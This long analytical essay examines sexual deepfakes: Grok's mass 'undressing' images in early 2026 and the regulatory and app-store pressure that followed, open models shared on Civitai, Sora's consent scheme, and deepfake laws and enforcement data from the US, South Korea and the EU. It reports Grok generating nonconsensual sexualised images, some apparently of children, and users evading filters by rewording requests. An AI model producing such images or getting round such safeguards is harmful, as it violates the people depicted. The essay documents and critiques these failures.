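By 2025 OpenAI, Google, Midjourney and xAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, all had written rules prohibiting sexual images of real people. They agreed less about other deepfakes. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, declined requests that named a public figure. In August 2024 xAI gave Grok an image generator that drew politicians freely, and in March 2025 OpenAI began to allow pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out.

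The sexual rule was also weaker in practice than on paper. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a *WIRED* report that people had used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to reduce women in photographs to bikinis. It also cites a 404 Media article from May 2025, whose headline already reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X. This was probably partly because companies had built their filters mainly to catch nudity. A picture of a woman in a bikini isn't nude, but a woman who posted a photograph of herself in a coat hasn't agreed to be shown that way.

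### Grok at the turn of 2026

In late December 2025, many X users began asking Grok for undressed images of people. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from the week ending January 1. The group found that 53 percent of the images showed people in minimal attire and that 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. Bloomberg reported on January 7 that Grok was producing about 6,700 undressed images an hour.

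The largest estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, is that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, around 23,000 of which seemed to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls the figure for children a minimum, but it is extrapolated from about 100 pictures found in a sample of 20,000 from roughly 4.6 million images. The number of sexual deepfakes is unknown because the three million also include images of people in swimwear and people who may not exist. If only a tenth of the three million were sexual deepfakes, Grok made about 300,000 of them in eleven days, roughly seven times the number of videos that MrDeepFakes had collected in nearly six years.

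The table sets out what happened next, in January 2026.

| When | Pressure | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| First days of January | Criticism from women, journalists and campaigners | Musk warned users against making illegal images. Grok went on making them |
| January 5 to 9 | Ofcom demanded an explanation by January 9. US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the apps | On January 9, X limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers |
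| January 10 to 14 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Ofcom opened a formal investigation, and so did California's attorney general | On January 14, X said Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothing, and would block some image generation where it is illegal |
| By January 30 | Apple rejected an update to the Grok app and threatened to remove it | xAI submitted further versions until Apple approved one |

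Criticism alone had not changed the tool by the time Ofcom's deadline arrived. X made a slight change that day, but Ding and colleagues note that free users could still make the images through Grok's website and app. The second change went further. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop "undressing" real people in places where this is illegal. That part of the promise protected women only where legislatures had already banned the practice.

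X had good reason to take Ofcom seriously because the regulator can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, according to Ofcom (2026), it can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it.

Apple's role became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter the company had sent to three senators. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple had found the X and Grok apps in breach of its guidelines, which forbid "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content. Apple told xAI that its first changes "didn't go far enough." X then fixed its app to Apple's satisfaction, but the next version of Grok also failed, and Apple warned that it might remove Grok.

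This is the clearest case of pressure working, because Apple refused a weak fix and received a better one, but it doesn't show what Apple would have done if lawmakers and campaigners had stayed silent. Apple also settled for substantial improvement, and NBC News found that users could still get round some of the restrictions by rewording their requests. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentions a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented. When Reuters tried much the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three refused, so Grok's main rivals had not followed its example in giving up the rule.

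Official investigations have been slow. By October 14, 2026, nine months after opening its case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding and had narrowed the inquiry to X's duties on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom also can't investigate the separate Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover images made that way (Digital Watch, *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*). The European Commission was still investigating X in early December.

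So the threat of legal action seems to have made X act within days, but eleven months later regulators had penalised nobody. Vergnolle worries about what companies will learn if the Commission imposes no serious consequences. She found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item." According to internal documents she cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. In her view, the company removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

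### Models that anyone can download

Apple and Ofcom could put pressure on xAI because it runs Grok on its own computers. An open model is out of their reach because anyone can download its files and change it. Users often do this by training a small add-on file, called a LoRA, that can enable the model to draw a particular person.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Will Hawkins and two Oxford colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share AI image models. These had been downloaded about 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The tag was applied loosely, and one person it covered had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a second sample that the researchers labelled by hand, roughly 2,080 models depicted real people, and 96 percent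 of those targeted women.

These counts measure tools, and a downloaded model can be used to make thousands of pictures or none. It is also hard to tell a model's purpose from its tags. About 14.5 percent of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy," and only 46 models were tagged "nsfw," internet shorthand for sexual material. Civitai's terms forbade showing real people in a suggestive way but didn't clearly forbid models that could produce such pictures, so an uploader could stay within the rules by advertising the model with a modest portrait.

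Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, banned content published without the consent of the people shown. Among its models based on Flux, a popular open image generator, 14.5 percent depicted a real person, compared with 35 percent on Civitai. The stricter rule may explain some of this gap, but the two sites also attract different users, and the researchers selected models from them in different ways. Even 14.5 percent is high for a site with such a rule.

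Civitai could police uploads when it tried. The researchers found no models on the site designed to make photorealistic pictures of children, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images. The celebrity models would probably have been easier to reduce than their number suggests, because all of them came from 2,804 accounts, one of which uploaded 975.

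In the spring of 2025 Civitai banned all content based on the likeness of real people, living or dead. Money seems to have been the main reason. Its card processor stopped handling its payments that May, and Civitai told users that prospective replacements required the ban. Women's complaints and the site's own stated belief in a right to one's likeness had not led to a ban. A card company can act faster than a prosecutor because it can cut off a site's income without proving a crime, but it can also do this to lawful businesses without having to justify it.

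After the ban, users copied more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media reporting that Ding and colleagues cite. That is about a seventh of the number of celebrity models in the Oxford count, although the two collections won't match exactly. Most of the models may therefore have become harder for casual users to find, but people who had already downloaded them kept their copies.

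Even the company that releases an open model cannot withdraw it. In August 2024 the AI company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator it had released in 2022. Other people put it back on Hugging Face, and when the Oxford researchers checked some months later, users were downloading it more than three million times a month.

### Who else can refuse

Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into eleven kinds. Some make or spread the images, and others help people find the tools, keep the services running or collect the money. Their classification helps show where one company's refusal to provide its technology matters, which is mostly where a site would struggle to find a replacement.

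MrDeepFakes, the most striking case, had survived seven years of bad publicity when the forum announced in May 2025 that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service and that lost data made it impossible to continue. Nobody outside knows which company this was or why it acted. In an audit of 85 undressing websites, the publication Indicator found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. These three companies could also have quickly inconvenienced most of the sites, though some sites would have found other suppliers.

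App stores can also refuse to carry an app, but they share in its revenue. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, reported 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in pictures or put them in bikinis. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million, though some users presumably wanted them for other things. That same month, Apple was threatening xAI while its own store offered dozens of apps that could make similar pictures. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after the press covered the report.

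Search engines have done little. The researcher Genevieve Oh ran thousands of Google searches on 100 public figures, including singers and chess players. Nearly every search for a name with the word "deepfake" returned a deepfake pornography site on the first page. In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general, who have the power to sue, sent letters asking the search companies to add warnings and steer people away from such material. They also asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to drop sellers of sexual deepfakes and the tools for making them.

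American legislators have mostly left these companies alone. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read, only five explicitly mention technology companies, and two of those deal with reporting or removing images on websites. In May 2026 Minnesota went further and barred anyone who runs a website or app from letting people use it to "nudify" a picture. In most states, a company that keeps serving an undressing site still risks little more than bad press.

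### Asking permission first

A company can also require consent before it depicts anyone. When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, it blocked videos of living people unless they had opted in. A user who wanted to appear recorded a short clip of their face and voice, decided who else could use the likeness, and could later withdraw permission or delete videos that included them. An opt-in rule protects private people much better than an opt-out, because it covers even those who have never heard of the app.

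The rule had gaps from the start. The actor Bryan Cranston found that people had made videos of him although he had not opted in. He went to his union, and in October OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. The rule also did not cover dead people. Users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr., which OpenAI stopped after his estate objected. It also let representatives of other recently deceased public figures ask for the same treatment, which amounted to an opt-out for dead people who had someone to act for them. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had fooled the app's identity check within a day of the launch. The company had a commercial interest in making this claim, but some voice-cloning firms' consent checks had failed in a similar way.

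Consent in advance also doesn't settle what people may do with a likeness. Someone who lets everyone use their face for comedy sketches may be horrified by a humiliating one. And OpenAI's rule covered only its own app. Ding and colleagues report that people are now adapting open video models to make sexual deepfakes, as they did with image models.

### What a lone defector gains

Suppose ten companies offer equally good image generators, and 100,000 people would pay $10 a month for one that makes sexual deepfakes (the numbers are invented). If all ten allow the deepfakes, each earns about $100,000 a month from these customers. If nine refuse, the tenth earns $1 million a month. Each company that joins a voluntary pledge to refuse therefore increases what another could earn by breaking it.

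The defector also attracts all of the criticism, but that does it little harm unless somebody acts on it. If removal from the App Store would lose the company $5 million a month in ordinary subscriptions, defecting is no longer profitable. The threat has less effect on a business that sells only undressing, because it has no ordinary customers to lose. This may be why Apple could get xAI to act while small undressing sites keep reappearing.

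Still, restraint by AI companies can hold back many people even when some companies don't take part. Anyone who wanted a sexual deepfake in 2025 could have found an undressing site, but such images flooded X when a familiar app would make one in response to a single sentence. Many of those users had presumably never looked for a specialist tool. If so, refusals by ChatGPT and Gemini had been restraining casual users, though they did little to stop determined ones, until a single large company's app began fulfilling these requests.

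European legislators have now made refusal a legal duty. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes a ban, in effect since December 2, 2026, on marketing or using in the European Union any AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and general systems whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Euronews, 2026). A company like xAI can therefore no longer treat safeguards as optional in Europe. It is less clear how regulators will treat the maker of an open model that other people have retrained, because the ban also refers to results that people can get without significant technical changes.

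NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge a law, but fines also do little to deter site owners nobody can find. The Commission seems to expect this problem. On the day the ban started, it asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their platforms, according to Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026).

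## What happened after deepfake laws passed

The European ban is only days old, but some laws against sexual deepfakes have been in force long enough for researchers and police to count what followed. Their counts measure different things, partly because countries have criminalized different acts.

### What the laws forbid

Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compares deepfake laws for the Northern Ireland Assembly, where the justice minister plans to create new offences. Many countries punish people who share sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number also punish people who make or request them.

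| Place | What the law punishes | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Making a sexual deepfake, and also buying, saving, possessing or watching one | 7 years for making, 3 for the others |
| England and Wales | Making or requesting one, under a 2025 Act, as well as sharing | Low for making or requesting, since only magistrates' courts try those cases |
| Australia (federal law) | Sending one, with a heavier penalty if the sender also made or altered it | 6 years, or 7 |
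| United States (federal law) | Publishing one, or threatening to | 2 years |
| Florida | Making or requesting one, or possessing one in order to promote it maliciously | 5 years |

The man in Öhman's example, who makes a pornographic deepfake that nobody else will see, commits a crime in South Korea and in England but not under either of the federal laws in the table. English prosecutors must show that he made the picture intentionally, without the woman's consent and without reasonably believing that he had it, but they don't have to prove a motive. Irish law, by contrast, requires that the person who shares an image meant to cause harm or was reckless about causing it. That could excuse many people, since most of those who admitted sharing an intimate image in the 2017 American survey said they had meant no harm.

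Rothman (2026) writes in *Reframing Deepfakes* that American legislators have passed hundreds of laws on deepfakes in a few years, and that their definitions differ over whether a deepfake has to deceive anybody. California's law on intimate images applies even if no viewer believes the image is real. The Texas law on sexual deepfakes, as it stood in 2024, covered only those made with intent to deceive. Members of MrDeepFakes used to advise one another to mark their videos as fake, which might have given them a defence in Texas.

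### Building a comparison

The most careful attempt to measure the effect of a deepfake law is by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, who studied the weeks around the passage of the Take It Down Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025, and President Trump had already said he would sign it, so people could expect it to become law. The site MrDeepFakes announced its closure on May 5. The two events were too close together to separate their effects, so the researchers treated them as a single shock and looked at what happened on three other sites.

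A simple count before and after would not be enough, because a site may have been growing anyway. They therefore used a method called synthetic control, which economists developed to judge policies that affect only one place. (The name has nothing to do with synthetic media.) The researchers take the section of a site where people post deepfakes and build a stand-in for it out of the same site's other pornographic sections, which a deepfake law shouldn't affect. The stand-in is a weighted average:

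extra posts = actual posts − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

The weights, which are never negative and add up to 1, make the stand-in follow the deepfake section as closely as possible in the weeks before the law. They stay fixed after the law, and any gap that opens is the estimated effect.

In an example with invented numbers, a deepfake section gets 100 posts a week before the law, while two ordinary sections get 80 and 180. Weighting the ordinary sections by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a stand-in of 64 + 36 = 100 posts, matching the deepfake section. After the law, the ordinary sections grow to 90 and 190, so the stand-in rises to 72 + 38 = 110. If the deepfake section now gets 150 posts, an estimated 40 of them are extra.

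Some gap will always open by chance. To judge whether it is unusual, the researchers divide the average squared gap after the date by the average squared gap before it. A high ratio means that the section followed its stand-in closely and then departed from it. They repeat the exercise for each ordinary section, as if Congress had aimed the law at it. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio of 27 sections, a section drawn at random would have had a 1 in 27 chance of ranking first, or 3.7 percent. Researchers usually want this figure, the p-value, to be below 5 percent.

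### What people did on three sites

The data cover 48 weeks, from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 after the House vote. Website A, which the researchers don't name, is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a hidden section for deepfakes that anyone can enter with a free account. Website B is an image site where people label their own uploads, and it dates from 2006 or earlier. The third site is 4chan's request board, where most opening posts ask for sexual deepfakes.

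| Section | Average posts a week above the stand-in | Rank of its ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 | 3.7% |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 | 2.0% |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 53.5% |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 | 16.7% |
| 4chan, requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 10.0% |

Website A's deepfake section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period, so 737 extra posts is a large rise. It also gained about 111 more new or returning contributors a week than its stand-in. On 4chan, the researchers had only ten boards to compare after dropping unsuitable ones, so the test could not produce a p-value below 10 percent. An outage had also taken 4chan offline from April 14 to 25, so the site was still recovering when the House voted.

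The results from Website B are weaker evidence than they look. The "AI-generated" label covers all AI pornography, including pictures of people who don't exist. The two labels that best fit pictures of real people, "Fakes" and "Celebrities," showed no significant change. The researchers acknowledge that some users may have started avoiding those labels, but sexual deepfakes on Website B may also not have increased.

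Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro interpret the overall pattern as displacement and also describe net growth. Growth seems to account for more of the pattern than displacement does. MrDeepFakes had collected fewer than 49,000 posts over several years, or under 200 a week, so its members, at their old pace, could hardly have supplied 737 extra posts a week on Website A. The comparison is rough, since a MrDeepFakes post was often a video that took hours to make and a post elsewhere might be a single picture or a link.

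The law and the closure may have had nothing to do with the rise. On Website A, the deepfake section began to pull away from its stand-in in mid-March, six weeks before the House vote. The researchers suggest that users were anticipating the law, or reacting to a British deadline on March 16 for sites to assess their illegal content. When they reran the analysis from that date, they got almost the same gap, 763 posts a week. The rise therefore doesn't depend on which date they chose, but the analysis can't show which event, if either, caused it.

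AI image and video tools also got better and easier to use throughout 2025. That would add posts to a deepfake section but not to a section for amateur photographs, whatever Congress did, and no weighting of amateur photographs can correct for it. The Take It Down Act also covers real intimate pictures published without consent, and Website B's comparison sections include "Voyeur" and "Upskirt." If the law discouraged some people from posting there, the stand-in built from those sections would fall, and the rise in deepfakes would look larger than it was. This effect is probably small, because the researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites was taking pictures down.

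The study shows fairly well that news of the law didn't reduce posting. The press had covered the bill widely and MrDeepFakes had gone offline, yet people posted more on the two sites with the clearest data. But the data end more than six months before the first conviction under the Act and almost eight months before platforms had to remove anything, so no court had yet applied the law when people ignored it in the summer of 2025.

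The researchers compare the episode with two American laws against sex trafficking, known as FOSTA and SESTA. In 2018, two weeks after Congress passed them, two large sites for sex adverts stopped operating. Zeng, Danaher and Smith, whom they cite, found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or on violence against women, and within months there were many more adverts and visitors on offshore sites beyond the reach of American law. The comparison fits the websites better than the people posting on them. Sex workers needed customers, so they had to advertise somewhere, while a man who makes deepfakes for fun could stop. Few seem to have done so, which is, if anything, more discouraging than the sex adverts moving offshore.

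### Enforcement in the United States

On September 8, 2026, a judge sentenced James Strahler, the first person convicted under the Act, to 15 years in prison. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that Strahler had stalked several women, threatened them and sent them fake sexual images of themselves. He had also made and posted sexual images of local children. The maximum sentence for publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult is two years, so most of the 15 presumably came from the stalking and the child abuse material. People who saw only the headline might think the Act is far harsher than it is, which could deter more of them than the actual penalties would.

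The case shows why a federal law was useful, because Ohio had no law aimed at deepfakes. It also shows that prosecution didn't stop Strahler at first. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, and he went on harassing women after his release. They charged him again in April, and the FBI arrested him after more women came forward in June. He was also easy to identify for a deepfake maker, since he had been phoning and texting his victims. A member of Website A who never contacts the woman in the picture leaves the police much less evidence.

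Prosecutors can sometimes act against deepfake sites without a defendant, as the seizure of two sites' domains in June 2026 showed. The owner of a seized domain can register another, but loses the address that visitors knew and search engines listed.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces the 48-hour removal duty, which began on May 19, 2026. Platforms must also give people a way to request removal and take down any identical copies they know of. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the FTC wrote to a dozen undressing sites, threatening penalties of up to $53,088 for each violation. Victims can use a website the agency set up to report a platform that fails to act, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The agency was still publicising that route in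 September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Letters and a complaints form are a reasonable start for a duty a few months old, but they give little indication of how many pictures platforms have removed.

### South Korea's crackdown

South Korea has gone further than any other country in the table, and its police have published more figures. In August 2024 the public learned of chat rooms on Telegram where members shared sexual deepfakes of women they knew. That autumn the National Assembly toughened the law, and police began a nationwide crackdown.

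Enforcement had been poor until then. NPR (2024) reports that police made arrests in 48 percent of cases of faked sexual material in 2023, and cites a Korean broadcaster's finding that about half of the offenders who reached court got suspended sentences. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (The Star, 2025) reports that police took action in 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake cases, or 80 percent, in the first year of the crackdown. So both the likely penalty and the chance of being identified rose, as the earlier deterrence example required.

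Reported cases rose at first. The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers* gives an increase from 1.85 reports a day before the crackdown to 6.98 a day afterwards. Misuse itself is unlikely to have nearly quadrupled so quickly. Victims had learned that their reports would be taken seriously, so the early police figures can't show whether the law was working.

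The second year is more interesting. The table combines totals from The Korea Herald (2025) and 김 (2026), *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거*.

| Reported cases | Nov 2024 to Oct 2025 | Nov 2025 to Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | 1,553 | 1,168 |
| Sexual material involving minors | 1,513 | 1,314 |
| Illegal filming | 857 | 1,115 |
| All online sexual offences | 4,413 | 4,411 |

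Deepfake cases fell by a quarter. In a slightly different comparison, police counted 1,176 cases in the first ten months of 2026, against 1,603 a year earlier, and credited the fall to heavier punishment and the government's wider response. (The 1,176 is a little more than the table's total for a longer period, so police evidently count cases in more than one way.) The fall is more impressive because police ran 879 undercover investigations into online sexual offences, more than three times as many as the year before, and extra policing normally turns up extra cases.

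Yet the total for all online sexual offences hardly changed, because cases of illegal filming rose by about 30 percent. Some offenders may have switched to illegal filming, or the police may have classified borderline cases differently. The Korea Herald's *No. of deepfake sex videos up for review exceeds last year's figure* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt, reporting that more than 17,000 deepfake sex videos had come before the country's media regulator by August 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

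Both trends could be real. The police count offences they can investigate, while the regulator counts videos, which may be hosted on foreign sites and made by people beyond the reach of Korean police. Officials complained about this problem at an Amnesty International forum in August, according to *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (Jung, 2026). A law could stop many schoolboys from making deepfakes of their classmates, but the regulator's figure would not reflect that success if the total number of videos online kept rising.

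Teenagers made up 61.8 percent of deepfake suspects in the first year and 59 percent in the second. Of the 573 suspects police arrested in 2024, 94 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment in South Korea, so the seven-year maximum sentence did not apply to them. Schools can impose a penalty that pupils feel sooner. The Asia Business Daily's *Teenager Referred to Prosecutors for Producing and Distributing Deepfake Sexual Crime Content* (2026) reports a 2026 case in which a high school pupil faked sexual pictures of three classmates. A school committee made the pupil change schools, while police sent the case to prosecutors.

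In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, a ban far ahead of public opinion fails because nobody reports offenders. Undercover work also avoids this problem. South Korea punishes buying a sexual deepfake and even watching one, though people in the YouGov survey objected least to watching. But police who have arrested a seller don't need his customers to report each other. One man in his twenties had advertised for about three years that he would make deepfakes of people's acquaintances. After catching him, police arrested 112 men who had sent him pictures and paid.

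Some people will risk making deepfakes even when they know the law well. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that a Seoul police officer was arrested by colleagues in September 2026. He had allegedly made more than 400 sexual deepfakes of people he knew while serving as an officer, over a period of more than two years that covered the whole crackdown.

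### What the critics say

Civil-liberties groups in the United States mostly accept that publishing a sexual deepfake is wrong, but they object to the Take It Down Act's 48-hour rule because they expect it to make platforms remove lawful pictures. If a removal request has only a 1 in 20 chance of being valid, a platform that leaves the picture up faces an expected penalty of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650. If it takes the picture down, it loses a post worth perhaps a few cents, and the Act protects it from lawsuits over removals made in good faith. A sensible company will therefore remove nearly every picture it receives a request about, including news photographs, art, and pictures that performers published themselves. People can also file false requests to get a critic's posts removed.

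The second objection concerns who enforces the rule. In March 2025 Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. He dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners the same month. An agency that answers to him could pursue the platforms he dislikes and leave his friends alone. Others doubt the agency's judgement more than its fairness. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) argues that an FTC settlement with a large pornography company could wreck prosecutions over child abuse images. If a company searches its users' files under government orders, courts could treat it as acting for the government and throw out the evidence as the product of an illegal search. That case wasn't brought under the Take It Down Act, but the FTC now enforces both the settlement and the Act.

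Courts may also limit how far American legislators can copy South Korea. Cole mentions an August 2026 federal appeals court ruling that the First Amendment protects possessing AI-made child abuse images at home if no real child appears in them. Sexual deepfakes show real people, so the ruling doesn't settle whether legislators can ban watching them, but such a ban would face a serious challenge.

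The critics' best argument for norms comes from a dispute over Minnesota's ban on undressing tools, which xAI sued to block in July 2026. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, thinks the tools are bad and that people should shun those who use them, but he also thinks the law is hopelessly overbroad. "Norms take time to form," he writes, and an unconstitutional law doesn't help them along, because it lets Elon Musk pose as a defender of free speech. The argument has some force, because if a court strikes the law down, many people will hear that undressing apps are legal, and that message would work against the norm. But the argument applies only to badly drafted laws. Minnesota's legislators could also reply that shunning had been possible since 2018, when Reddit closed the first deepfake community, and the apps had multiplied anyway.

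### A remedy even when the volume doesn't fall

Defenders of these laws can accept nearly everything in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study, because their case doesn't depend on the total number of sexual deepfakes falling. A victim usually cares about a few pictures posted where people she knows will see them.

Suppose someone posts a faked nude of a teacher on a large social network, where 100 people a day look at it. If it stays up for a year, it gets 36,500 views. If she files a request on the first day and the platform removes it two days later, it gets about 300, a reduction of more than 99 percent. A count of deepfakes posted would not show this benefit, because the number is the same in both cases.

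She would have had trouble getting that result without a statute. She could sue for defamation, since the picture falsely suggests that she posed for it. Ross (2026), in *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, thinks such claims will often meet the basic test, but some courts ask whether a statement *should* lower someone's reputation as well as whether it would. A judge who believes that nobody should think less of a woman for posing nude might dismiss her case, even though her neighbours do think less of her. In Elizabeth Peck's whiskey case, Justice Holmes considered only what respectable people would in fact think. Under a removal law her reputation isn't at issue, since she only has to show that the picture is of her and that she didn't agree to it.

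The remedy depends on the site's willingness to comply, which varies among the three sites in the study. Website B keeps a list of more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it says it will not host. 4chan explains how to file a request under the Act, but its posts disappear within days, often before anyone could act on a request. Website A offers no way to request removal. Its domains and hosting trace to Belize and a changing set of suppliers, so any pressure would have to be applied to those suppliers or to the search engines that send people there. The critics' fear of excessive removal therefore applies to large platforms with lawyers, while the victims' complaint concerns sites built for abuse, which will remove nothing until suppliers or search engines cut them off.

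Even where the law gives victims rights, someone has to find the images and get them removed. In South Korea, paid staff at the National Center for Digital Sexual Crime Response in Seoul search the internet for illegal pictures on victims' behalf, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). The centre dealt with 3,052 victims aged 19 or under in 2025, counting all digital sex crimes, Jung's *Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (2026) reports. Victims' legal rights did not change when political deadlock shut down the country's media regulator for part of 2024, but more than 12,000 illegal sexual images were left awaiting removal, according to Monash Lens' *The paradox of digital safety* (2025).
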